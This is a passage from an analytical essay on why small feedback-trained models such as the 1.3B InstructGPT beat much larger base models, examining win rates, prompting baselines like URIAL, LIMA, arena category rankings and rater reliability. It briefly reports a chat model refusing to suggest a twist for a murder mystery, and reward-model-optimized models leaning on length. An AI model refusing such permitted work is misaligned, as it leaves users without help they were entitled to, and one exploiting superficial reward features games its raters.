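$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the model, measured as the average log ratio. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 11%. On this account, most of the benefit of feedback comes early and cheaply, which helps to explain how a modest dataset could outweigh a hundredfold difference in size.

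*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models trained with DPO and similar methods relied more on simple features such as length. If the same is true of PPO, part of a small model's lead could come from those features.

### The win rates and their common opponent

Ouyang's main measure was each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model. The team chose this opponent because it performed near the middle of the range, so no model would win or lose almost every comparison. The test set had 3,196 prompts, an average of fewer than two per customer.

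The team carefully fine-tuned the comparison model on the demonstrations for 16 passes and picked the final version by its reward-model score. Its loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but further passes still improved raters' opinion of it.

Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. The pattern changed little with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with raters who had not helped to train the models. The paper shows most of the win rates only as points on graphs, plotted by model size.

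The percentages that the text does give all concern larger models:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first model |
|---|---|
| 175B InstructGPT against the 175B SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| 175B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 with worked examples | 71 ± 4% |
| 1.3B InstructGPT against 175B GPT-3 | No direct figure published |

The paper doesn't state the size of the model behind the 73.4%, but gives the figure in a comparison among 175B models. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and their widths suggest that each of the two results against GPT-3 is based on about 500 comparisons.

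The 85% and 71% figures come from comparisons between models of equal size, so they measure what the training achieved. Neither is the margin by which the 1.3B model won.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates how much extra pretraining would be needed to match the benefit of a cheaper technique, a quantity called the compute-equivalent gain. It interprets the main graph as showing that moving from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to RLHF raised the win rate more than a 130-fold increase in model size did. On that reading, raters preferred the 1.3B model with RLHF to the 175B SFT model more than 50% of the time.

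This allows a rough estimate of the win rate for the missing pair. By the Bradley-Terry calculation used earlier for the summarizers, the 73.4% and the 85% imply that the SFT model would beat GPT-3 about 67% of the time. If the 1.3B model only tied with the SFT model, it would beat GPT-3 at the same rate.

The paper's other results show how far such a calculation can be off. The team also fine-tuned two 175B models on public collections of language tasks, and these won 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the SFT model. Bradley-Terry predicts that the 175B InstructGPT would beat them 87% and 88% of the time, but it won 78% and 79% of the direct comparisons. These results were closer than predicted, the opposite of the pattern among related Llama models. A correction of the same size would lower GPT-3's win rate against the SFT model from 33% to about 17% and raise the estimate for the 1.3B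 model to about 74%. A win rate between two thirds and three quarters is therefore plausible, but this estimate depends on one reading of a graph and on a formula that fits these data only loosely.

### From GPT-3 to prompted GPT-3, SFT and PPO

Plain GPT-3 did worst with raters. Adding a well-chosen prompt with worked examples improved its results substantially, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them further, and PPO produced the best results. Adding pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, made little difference to raters.

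*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* also gives figures for the earlier steps. Prompting was worth more than a 130-fold increase in model size, and supervised fine-tuning was worth more than a further 30-fold increase. Multiplying the gains from fine-tuning and RLHF gives a combined gain equivalent to an increase of over 3,900-fold.

A large multiplier can mean that the technique helps a lot or that size helps very little on this measure. Size seems to have helped little here, since a good prompt improved ratings more than having 130 times as many parameters did. According to the analysis, the preference figure is also too optimistic, because the reinforcement learning was optimizing for raters' preferences. The analysis found little or no gain from InstructGPT's training on most standard language tests.

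If a good prompt improves ratings more than a 130-fold increase in size does, a prompted 1.3B GPT-3 should already beat the plain 175B model without any training on human feedback. The 1.3B InstructGPT model's win over plain 175B GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence for RLHF in particular. Beating the prompted 175B model is better evidence that training of some kind helps, but only the comparison with the 175B SFT model is evidence about what the rankings and PPO added.

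Even that last comparison mixes several differences. Customers supplied only 1,430 of the prompts used for demonstrations, but 26,584 of those used for rankings and all 31,144 of those used for reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so the PPO models had been trained on far more requests like the ones in the test. The demonstrations were also short. Half of those for contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that imitates them may well give answers that raters find thin.

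As with the summarizers, the supervised model had less relevant human work to learn from. A 175B model fine-tuned on 30,000 full-length answers to customers' requests would have been harder to beat, but Ouyang's team did not train one. However, people can rank answers faster than they can write good ones, and the prompts for the reinforcement learning step needed no human work. Part of the advantage of RLHF is that it can use data that takes so little human work, and a perfectly equal comparison would leave that out.

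### The InstructGPT models that OpenAI sold

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it made InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers. It added in a footnote that these were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". Many readers still assumed they were the models from the paper.

In late 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models and their training methods. It had trained text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and some smaller models with FeedME ("feedback made easy"), which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Of the main models on sale, only text-davinci-003 was trained using PPO with a reward model.

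FeedME uses human judgment only to select training examples. An output that scored 7 becomes an example to imitate, and one that scored 2 is thrown away, so the model learns nothing about what to avoid. The outputs came from various OpenAI models, and if some of those had been trained with PPO, FeedME would have passed on part of PPO's effect.

The disclosure overturned at least one published explanation. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrected an earlier essay that had blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in text-davinci-002's answers. The model turned out not to have been trained with RLHF. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a later forum discussion, one participant doubted that OpenAI had lied outright but thought it had done little as an organization to clear up the confusion. Another admitted to the same misreading and asked for an example of anyone who had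 avoided it before the index appeared.

None of this affects the comparison in the paper, because Ouyang's raters judged the PPO-ptx models themselves. It does affect studies from 2022 onward that used the commercial models and attributed the results to RLHF. A difference between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 reflects training on demonstrations and selected outputs, and perhaps changes to the base model. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, but OpenAI noted that it generally used the best data available at the time, so the two models may also differ in their data.

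## Checking whether the larger model was set up to do the task

The 175B GPT-3 may have lost to the smaller InstructGPT because it couldn't do what customers asked, or because its prompt didn't set it up to do so. If GPT-3 lacked the ability, feedback gave a small model an ability that a hundredfold increase in size had not. If the prompt was the problem, a better one should remove much of the small model's lead.

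### A frog story and a list of exercises

Ouyang and colleagues asked the 175B versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 wrote three more writing prompts, including one about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible.

GPT-3's French was fluent and its prompts were on theme, so French wasn't the obstacle. The researchers chose the request to illustrate this behavior, but they didn't select among the outputs. In another example, they asked what a list does in a piece of code, and GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. It answered that question about half the time, which suggests that it often failed because it didn't recognize the task. Recent base models can do the same. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a 3B base model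 from Mistral's Ministral family continuing an instruction as text, while the instruction-tuned version answers it.

Raters also checked the answers to customers' prompts for specific faults. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task, obey explicit limits (such as "two paragraphs or less"), and respond in a way suitable for a customer assistant. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

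A model that writes more exercises instead of doing the one it was given fails on the first three counts, however capable it is. Invented facts are harder to interpret, because a base model's training does little to keep it within the supplied text, but staying within it may also take skill. These ratings pool the three model sizes, so they don't show how the 1.3B model compared with the 175B GPT-3.

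### Two hours of work on a prompt

The team tried to help GPT-3 by putting a prefix, a piece of text containing worked examples, before every customer request. Two of the authors held a contest to find it, in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and came up with two prefixes. The team chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

The prefix raised GPT-3's win rate against the 175B InstructGPT from 15% to 29%, where 50% would be an even split, but GPT-3 still lost to the 1.3B model. Four candidate prefixes and two hours of work are a modest test of prompting, especially compared with the rankings that contractors made for 33,000 prompts. The prefix, the request and the answer also had to fit together within the roughly 2,000 tokens that GPT-3 could process at a time.

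To see whether training on any large set of instructions would be enough, the researchers fine-tuned two 175B models on public collections of language tasks, one on FLAN and the other on T0. They used about a million examples from each collection and chose the version of each model with the highest reward-model score. For FLAN, that score had stopped rising after 400,000 examples. Raters preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. On the 1-to-7 quality scale, both models did only about as well as GPT-3 with the winning prefix.

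Training on a million examples from public collections helped about as much as a prompt that took an hour to write. Ouyang's team offered two reasons. The collections favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The requests in the collections are also less varied.

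### A better prompt for Llama 2

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave base models a much more carefully designed prompt. To see what chat training had changed, they first took answers by the 7B Llama 2 chat model and, at each token, gave the base model the question and the answer so far. The chat model's next token was the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time, and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the differences were largest near the start of an answer.

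This is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but it makes the base model look more capable than it is on its own, because at every step the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written. GPT-3 might well have continued the frog story if given the opening. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a different token early on can change whether the model answers at all.

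The team then wrote URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers. The sample answers open with a greeting, usually list numbered points and close in a friendly tone. The team tested the prompt on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful or provocative ones. GPT-4 scored responses to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored responses to the others for safety.

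| Model and setup | Helpfulness | Mean of the five qualities | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model | 4.10 | 4.36 | 5.00 |
| 70B base model, request in a simple template | 3.70 | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| 70B base model with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.69 | 4.96 |
| 70B chat model | 4.50 | 4.60 | 5.00 |

When the prompt contained only the request, the 70B base model lost to a chat model a tenth its size, much as GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT. After three examples were added to the prompt, the base model beat the smaller chat model and even the 70B chat model.

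However, GPT-4 did the scoring, and the human check was small and compared only models of the same size. On 100 examples, people preferred the 70B base model with URIAL 16.5% of the time and the 70B chat model 8.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. The chat model lost some comparisons because it was too cautious, such as when it refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

Human feedback also influenced the prompt indirectly. Lin and colleagues modeled its example answers on the style of ChatGPT and similar assistants, and they attributed that style to training on human feedback. Style mattered a great deal. With plainly written examples, the 7B base model scored 3.32 for helpfulness, compared with 4.22 with URIAL.

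### Newer models and follow-up questions

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a set of questions with follow-ups and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model and setup | First answer | Follow-up | Average |
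|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 7.14 | 5.91 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 |
| Llama 3 8B chat | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B base with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

The prompted Llama 2 70B base model again beat the 7B chat model. In the Llama 3 family, the small chat model won, even on first answers. Between generations, the 70B base model had hardly improved on this test while the chat models had improved a lot, so the Llama 3 result probably reflects better chat training.

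The weakness on follow-ups was partly another setup problem, because the URIAL prompt contains no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations to the prompt of the 8B Llama 3.1 base model, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.71. The instruction-tuned version scored 7.73.

The way a program picks each token mattered almost as much as the examples. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, while higher temperatures allow less likely ones. With a temperature of zero and a penalty on repetition, a 7B Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The fine-tuned version scored about the same under all the settings. Running every model at a high temperature therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage.

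Adding examples to the prompt helped until there were 10 to 30, but choosing them well helped more. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best and repeated the search twice. This raised the 8B Llama 3.1 base model's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, not far below the instruction-tuned version's 8.27. But the team used MT-Bench itself to choose the examples, which inflates the gain. On another test, AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate rose only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

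### A thousand good demonstrations

If prompting isn't enough, the next step is to fine-tune the large model on a few very good answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with the 65B LLaMA model and 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public collection. The answers were long. Those from the forum Stack Exchange averaged over 500 tokens, while many of the demonstrations for InstructGPT were under 20.

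Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts and could declare a tie:

| Opponent | LIMA preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with PPO) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The first result is striking because LIMA had no feedback training. LIMA also beat a 65B model fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples. In a separate experiment with 7B models, Zhou and colleagues found that using up to 16 times as many examples from one source did not improve performance, while filtering for quality did. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

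The percentages make LIMA look better because they include ties. Its developers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledged that the people writing training prompts and test prompts had been in contact. The Claude result favors feedback. People preferred Claude outright 54% of the time, even though LIMA was larger and had been trained on a thousand good demonstrations. The paper gives Claude's size as 52B and describes its training as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The two models had different pretraining and different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

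LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product. It gave safe responses to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, and it could give a weak answer by chance. In conversation it failed in 15 of 42 turns, but in 1 of 46 after the team added 30 example dialogues to the training data.

Zhao's team compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. On the 7B Mistral model, the two methods gave about equally good first answers with up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving the answers, and with 4,000 examples the model came close to the official instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning also gave clearly better answers to follow-up requests, even though the examples contained none. A strong language model had generated the examples, so this method too may have relied on feedback-trained models.

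### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work found even smaller changes that reveal a base model's abilities. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set only the first two tokens of the answer. When they made the 7B Olmo 3 base model begin with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. For the 14B Qwen3 base model, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

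The reinforcement learning had mostly made such openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65%. How well an opening works depends on the pretraining data. Late in pretraining, Olmo was trained on synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83% of which begin with "Okay". When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated the training, "Chicken" became an effective opening too. A base model from 2026 has already been trained on text close to an assistant's work, so it is a poor guide to what a better prompt would have done for GPT-3.

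This reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, not raters' preferences, and a better setup may affect accuracy and preference differently. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) changed only how models choose their output, favoring whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. Accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose by as much as 25 points, matching reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which estimates preference, scores for three models rose only slightly, from 1.61 to 2.88, from 7.05 to 8.59 and from 14.82 to 17.65.

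Large base models depend less on instruction tuning to solve mathematics problems than small ones do. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) put eight worked examples in the prompt and gave each model 20 attempts at school mathematics problems. The 70B Llama 3 base model solved 95.4% and the instruction-tuned version 91.5%. On harder problems, tuning raised a 3B Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, while large base models often matched their tuned versions. But these scores count a problem as solved if any of the 20 attempts is right. A rater sees only one answer, and much of the value of tuning may be in improving the first attempt.

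Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, express this difference between having an ability and making it easy to use as a quantity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $T$ is a task and $\delta$ is a target score. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and it may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to parameters. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. Nobody can compute $C$ exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. However, the researchers typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to get the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained. After post-training,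 far shorter programs reached the same level.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more fine-tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that transferring only the surface-level changes from an aligned model to its base model was enough for safety, but left the base model behind the aligned one on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

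### How much of the gap a better setup closes

In Zhao's tests of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL closed about a third of the gap in first-answer quality between each base model, run with good decoding settings, and its instruction-tuned version. Searching for better examples closed between two thirds and three quarters of the gap, but the search had access to the test. On Llama 2 70B, URIAL closed the whole gap in Lin's evaluation and nearly all of it in Zhao's. A few thousand good demonstrations can do about as much for a 7B model, and more for its follow-up answers.

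The remainder can't be credited entirely to feedback, because the official Llama chat models and GPT-4 learned from demonstrations as well as feedback, and from far more of both than these experiments used. Feedback does seem to help a model answer well without a special prompt. Judging by comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude with LIMA, it can also improve quality beyond what a small set of good demonstrations achieves.

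Prompt formatting can also make a comparison unfair. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a 1.7B base model produced gibberish when its prompt contained special chat-format markers that it had never learned. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used a better design: it gave both base and post-trained models the same six worked examples before every request, and also tested most of the post-trained models in their usual chat format.

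A fair test of a small feedback-trained model against a larger base model would include the larger model in these setups:

- **The bare request**, which shows what an ordinary user would get.
- **A well-developed prompt**, with examples in the desired style and sample follow-ups if the test has them. The researchers should choose the examples on separate questions and try the same prompt on the small model.
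- **Suitable decoding settings and format**, chosen separately for each model.
- **Fine-tuning on good demonstrations**, at least a thousand full-length answers to the kinds of request in the test.
- **The same feedback training** as the small model, to show what size adds when the training is equal.

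## Checking which prompts were used

Even with a good prompt and suitable settings, a larger model can lose if most of the test's tasks suit the smaller one. OpenAI's 2020 summarizers had one task, summarizing Reddit posts, but InstructGPT's raters saw answers to many kinds of request, so InstructGPT's overall result depends on how common each kind was.

### What OpenAI's customers asked for

The test prompts, like most of the training prompts, came mainly from customers using an early version of InstructGPT in the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues left out requests from customers' finished products because consent was easier to get in the Playground, where a notice told people that OpenAI might train on what they typed. A business whose product classified a million reviews a day would therefore have gotten no extra weight in the test for that volume.

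For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang's team acknowledged that this biased the group toward the employees' contacts.

Contractors sorted customers' prompts into ten use cases. The examples below are based on fictional ones that the researchers modeled on real requests.

| Use case | Share of prompts | Median length in tokens | Example |
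|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | 52 | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | 18 | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 | Reply as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | 284 | Summarize a text for a second-grader |
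| Classification | 3.5% | 124 | Rate how sarcastic a writer is |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | 166 | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | 149 | List the place names in an article |

These shares describe the customer prompts used for the reward model, and the 3,196 test prompts may have differed somewhat. About 11.8% of the test prompts called for an answer based only on supplied information, compared with 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts, so the test probably included even less summarizing and extraction than the table suggests.

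The test prompts were also short. Half had 49 tokens or fewer, which is under 40 words, and a quarter had 17 or fewer. Prompts that short have little room for worked examples, which help a base model a lot.

Few of the prompts tested GPT-3's remaining strengths, such as reading comprehension and translation. Closed question answering, the use case closest to reading comprehension, made up 2.6% of customers' prompts, and translation was only part of the 6.6% for rewriting. GPT-3 did better on those tasks in public tests that score answers automatically, so raters might still have preferred InstructGPT's answers. But including more of those tasks would have given GPT-3 a better chance.

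### A second test, on prompts written for GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for InstructGPT models. The sample of customers may also have favored InstructGPT, since people whose tasks the early InstructGPT handled badly had a reason to stop using it.

The team therefore ran a second test, using prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these set up a pattern for the model to continue. One sample lists names for a baby boy, "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", and stops. Another gives categories for Apple and Facebook but leaves Fedex's blank. Others are the opening lines of a story. The instructions allowed raters to assume that if a prompt was the start of a story, the task was to continue it.

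The results changed little, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before. The team left out the version of GPT-3 with added worked examples because customers had already designed these prompts to work well with GPT-3.

This is a good reply to the objection that the instruction format decided the outcome. If GPT-3 had lost only because it continued instructions instead of following them, it should have done much better on prompts written to be continued. But the reply is incomplete, because some of the GPT-3 prompts were also bare requests, such as "Name some rare gems", and in others the customer's intent was unclear. InstructGPT had also been trained on this format. Contractors had written some of its training prompts with worked examples, and about 16% of the reward model's training prompts were in a continuation style.

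The second test used requests that were phrased differently, but they still came from OpenAI's customers. If those customers mainly wanted help with writing, they would have asked either model for it. The test therefore doesn't show how the 1.3B model would compare with GPT-3 on a different mix of tasks, such as mostly extraction and classification.

### How a change of mix can reverse a result

An overall win rate is a weighted average. If a share $s_k$ of the prompts are of kind $k$, and the small model wins a share $w_k$ of the comparisons on them, its overall win rate is

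$$W = \sum_k s_k\, w_k$$

Suppose that a small model wins 65% of comparisons on generation and brainstorming and 35% on everything else. These two win rates are invented, but generation and brainstorming did make up about 57% of the customers' prompts. With that mix, the small model wins overall:

$$0.57 \times 0.65 + 0.43 \times 0.35 \approx 0.52$$

If generation and brainstorming make up only 20% of the prompts, it loses clearly:

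$$0.20 \times 0.65 + 0.80 \times 0.35 = 0.41$$

The models and the raters' judgments are the same in both cases, but the winner changes when generation and brainstorming make up less than half of the prompts. On the arena scale, the small model goes from about 14 points ahead to about 63 points behind.

If the small model wins more than half the comparisons on every kind of prompt, changing the mix can shrink its lead but can't reverse it, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest component. An overall win rate of 52% isn't enough to establish this, since it could come from 65% on some kinds of prompt and 35% on others, or from 52% on all of them. To know which, readers need the win rate for each kind of prompt.

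### Llama 3 on easy and hard prompts

LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) breaks down real votes in this way. Soon after its release in April 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B reached the top of the arena's English leaderboard, alongside versions of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developers of those models have not published their sizes. Excluding ties, Llama 3 won between 47.7% and 51.3% of its votes overall against each of five such models.

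Llama 3's win rate varied a lot with the type of prompt. It won around 60% of the time on open-ended creative prompts, such as "Write the first chapter of a novel." It did worst on closed tasks such as mathematics and translation.

LMSYS also had GPT-4 Turbo check prompts against seven criteria of difficulty: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. In 1,000 contests with the three top-ranked models, Llama 3's win rate fell from at least 50% on prompts that met few of the criteria to around 40% on those that met most. A thousand votes over eight levels of difficulty is about 125 per level, so each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. The general decline is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one level.

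Repeated prompts and unusually active voters didn't explain Llama 3's success. About 9% of the prompts were duplicates, and removing them changed its win rate against each opponent by at most 1.4 points. Giving every voter equal weight raised its overall win rate from 54.1% to 54.3%.

Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, used Llama 3 70B to apply the same criteria to over a million arena prompts. About 20% met at least six criteria, and these became a separate category in which visitors' votes still ranked the models. "Hello" meets none of the criteria, while a request for the exact amounts of each nutrient in a hydroponic solution for lettuce meets six. The smaller Llama 3 8B was about level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general but ranked well below it on hard ones.

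By contrast, Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, did better on hard prompts than on English prompts in general. Li and colleagues noted that Phi-3 was trained for reasoning tasks. So the effect of hard prompts on a small model's results depends on what its training emphasized, not on size alone.

### Small models by category in November 2026

Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, ranked 427 models on all kinds of text prompt on November 22, 2026. It also ranks models separately on particular kinds of request, and on that date it ranked 425 on creative writing and 410 on mathematics. The table compares several small models with larger ones that ranked close to them overall. A lower number is a better rank.

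| Model | Overall | Creative writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B Alpha | 379 | 376 | 372 |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | 399 | 377 | 392 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 378 | 388 | 369 |
| | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B SimPO | 314 | 270 | 330 |
| Llama 3 70B | 316 | 303 | 301 |
| | | | |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 276 | 251 | 299 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 278 | 314 | 234 |

In each group, the smaller models rank above the larger one on creative writing and below it on mathematics. Gemma 2 9B SimPO, a Google model that outside researchers trained further on comparisons, ranks almost level with Llama 3 70B overall, but 33 places above it on creative writing and 29 places below it on mathematics.

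The last pair shows the largest shift. Gemma 3n E4B, a Google model designed to run in about as much memory as a 4-billion-parameter model, ranks 63 places above OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on creative writing but 65 places below it on mathematics. The two models differ less in computation per token than in total size, because gpt-oss-20b uses fewer than 4 billion of its roughly 20 billion parameters for any one token.

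These groups show how far ranks can shift, but not all other small models follow the pattern. Beta, a later version of Starling, ranks one place below Llama 2 70B on creative writing and eight places above it on mathematics. Differences of a few places may be within the margin of error.

Scores show the size of such a reversal better than ranks do. On coding prompts in May 2026, Arena gave gpt-oss-20b a score of 1369 and the 12B Gemma 3 model 1317, which implies that gpt-oss-20b would beat the Gemma model 57% of the time. On an overall Arena leaderboard, the Gemma model led by 1342 to 1317, which implies that it would win 54% of the time.

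Some small models outrank larger ones without a favorable mix of prompts. Gemma 4 26B, another Google model, ranks 107th overall, 116th on creative writing and 61st on mathematics. In all three rankings it is more than 100 places above Llama 3.1 405B, an older model about 15 times its size, so shifting votes between creative writing and mathematics would not reverse their order.

A language model sorts the prompts into categories, and it mislabels some of them. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories* compares the creative-writing classifier's labels with those from a more careful method. The classifier found 96.6% of the creative-writing prompts, but only two thirds of the prompts it labeled as creative writing were correctly labeled. If the current labels have similar errors, many votes in that category concern other tasks, and the real differences on creative writing may be larger than the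 ranks suggest.

The arena's mix of prompts also differs greatly from InstructGPT's. By Arena's count for the same date, about 3.1 million of its 9.2 million text votes, or a third, fall under software and IT, 16% under creative writing and 8% under mathematics. Ouyang's team described code as a tiny minority of InstructGPT's training data. The arena rank of a model trained to please the Playground's customers in 2021 therefore wouldn't show how well it served them.

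### Logged use, hard prompts and balanced sets

Logged requests are the natural choice for finding out which model a particular group of users will prefer, because common tasks get more weight. They also include requests that researchers might not think to write. LMSYS found in its 2024 paper on the arena that visitors' questions were varied enough, and distinguished models well enough, to support a ranking.

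Raw logs need cleaning, however. Many first-time visitors to the arena typed little more than a greeting. When Li and colleagues limited each of the thousand or so most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 appearances, they removed 8.6% of all votes. Long conversations can also distort the mix, so Arena (2025) counted only the first vote from each session when it described the topics in its newer data. Each of these decisions changes how much weight each kind of request gets, so a cleaned log no longer shows exactly how often people make each request. It also covers only one service's users, who have learned what its current models can do.

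Hard prompts are better at separating strong models, since almost any model can answer a greeting. They help an evaluator find out where a cheaper model will fail. But the seven criteria favor technical work. A request for the start of a short story about a man with an iPhone in 1930s America meets only three of them, so it doesn't count as hard, even though a good opening is difficult to write. An evaluator who used only hard prompts would learn little about most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted.

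A balanced set gives each kind of task the same number of prompts, so that rare tasks get a proper test. LMSYS tested *Vicuna*, an early open chat model, on eight categories with ten questions each. Equal weights are still a choice, and few users divide their requests evenly between role-play and mathematics. Ten questions per category is also far too few. A win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points across all 80 questions, and about 31 within one category.

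An evaluator with several hundred prompts of each kind can publish a separate win rate for each kind, and readers can apply their own weights. A company that mainly needs summaries could then give summarization most of the weight, instead of the 4.2% it had among OpenAI customers' prompts.

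## Checking who judged, and what they could notice

A win rate also depends on who judged the outputs. A customer who asks for a cover letter knows what the job is and will find out whether the letter worked, but InstructGPT's raters saw only the customer's prompt and the models' outputs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters could misjudge what a customer wanted, and contractors found the intent unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts.

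A rater's choice therefore measures which output looks more useful to a stranger guessing at its purpose. Raters can spot some faults without knowing the subject, such as when a model answers a request about the moon landing with four more requests. But a rater who doesn't know the date of the landing and doesn't look it up can't tell a wrong date from the right one.

### Forty contractors, usually one per comparison

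The team hired about 40 people through Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own answers on each task. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech. The screening didn't directly measure whether candidates could catch factual errors, and it favored people who ranked outputs as the researchers did. The researchers acknowledged that their own preferences shaped the models through the instructions they wrote and the questions they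 answered in a shared chat room.

To save money, the team usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. Where two contractors judged the same one, they agreed 72.6% of the time. A simple model shows how much noise that implies. Suppose that each rater independently picks the majority's favorite with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.84$$

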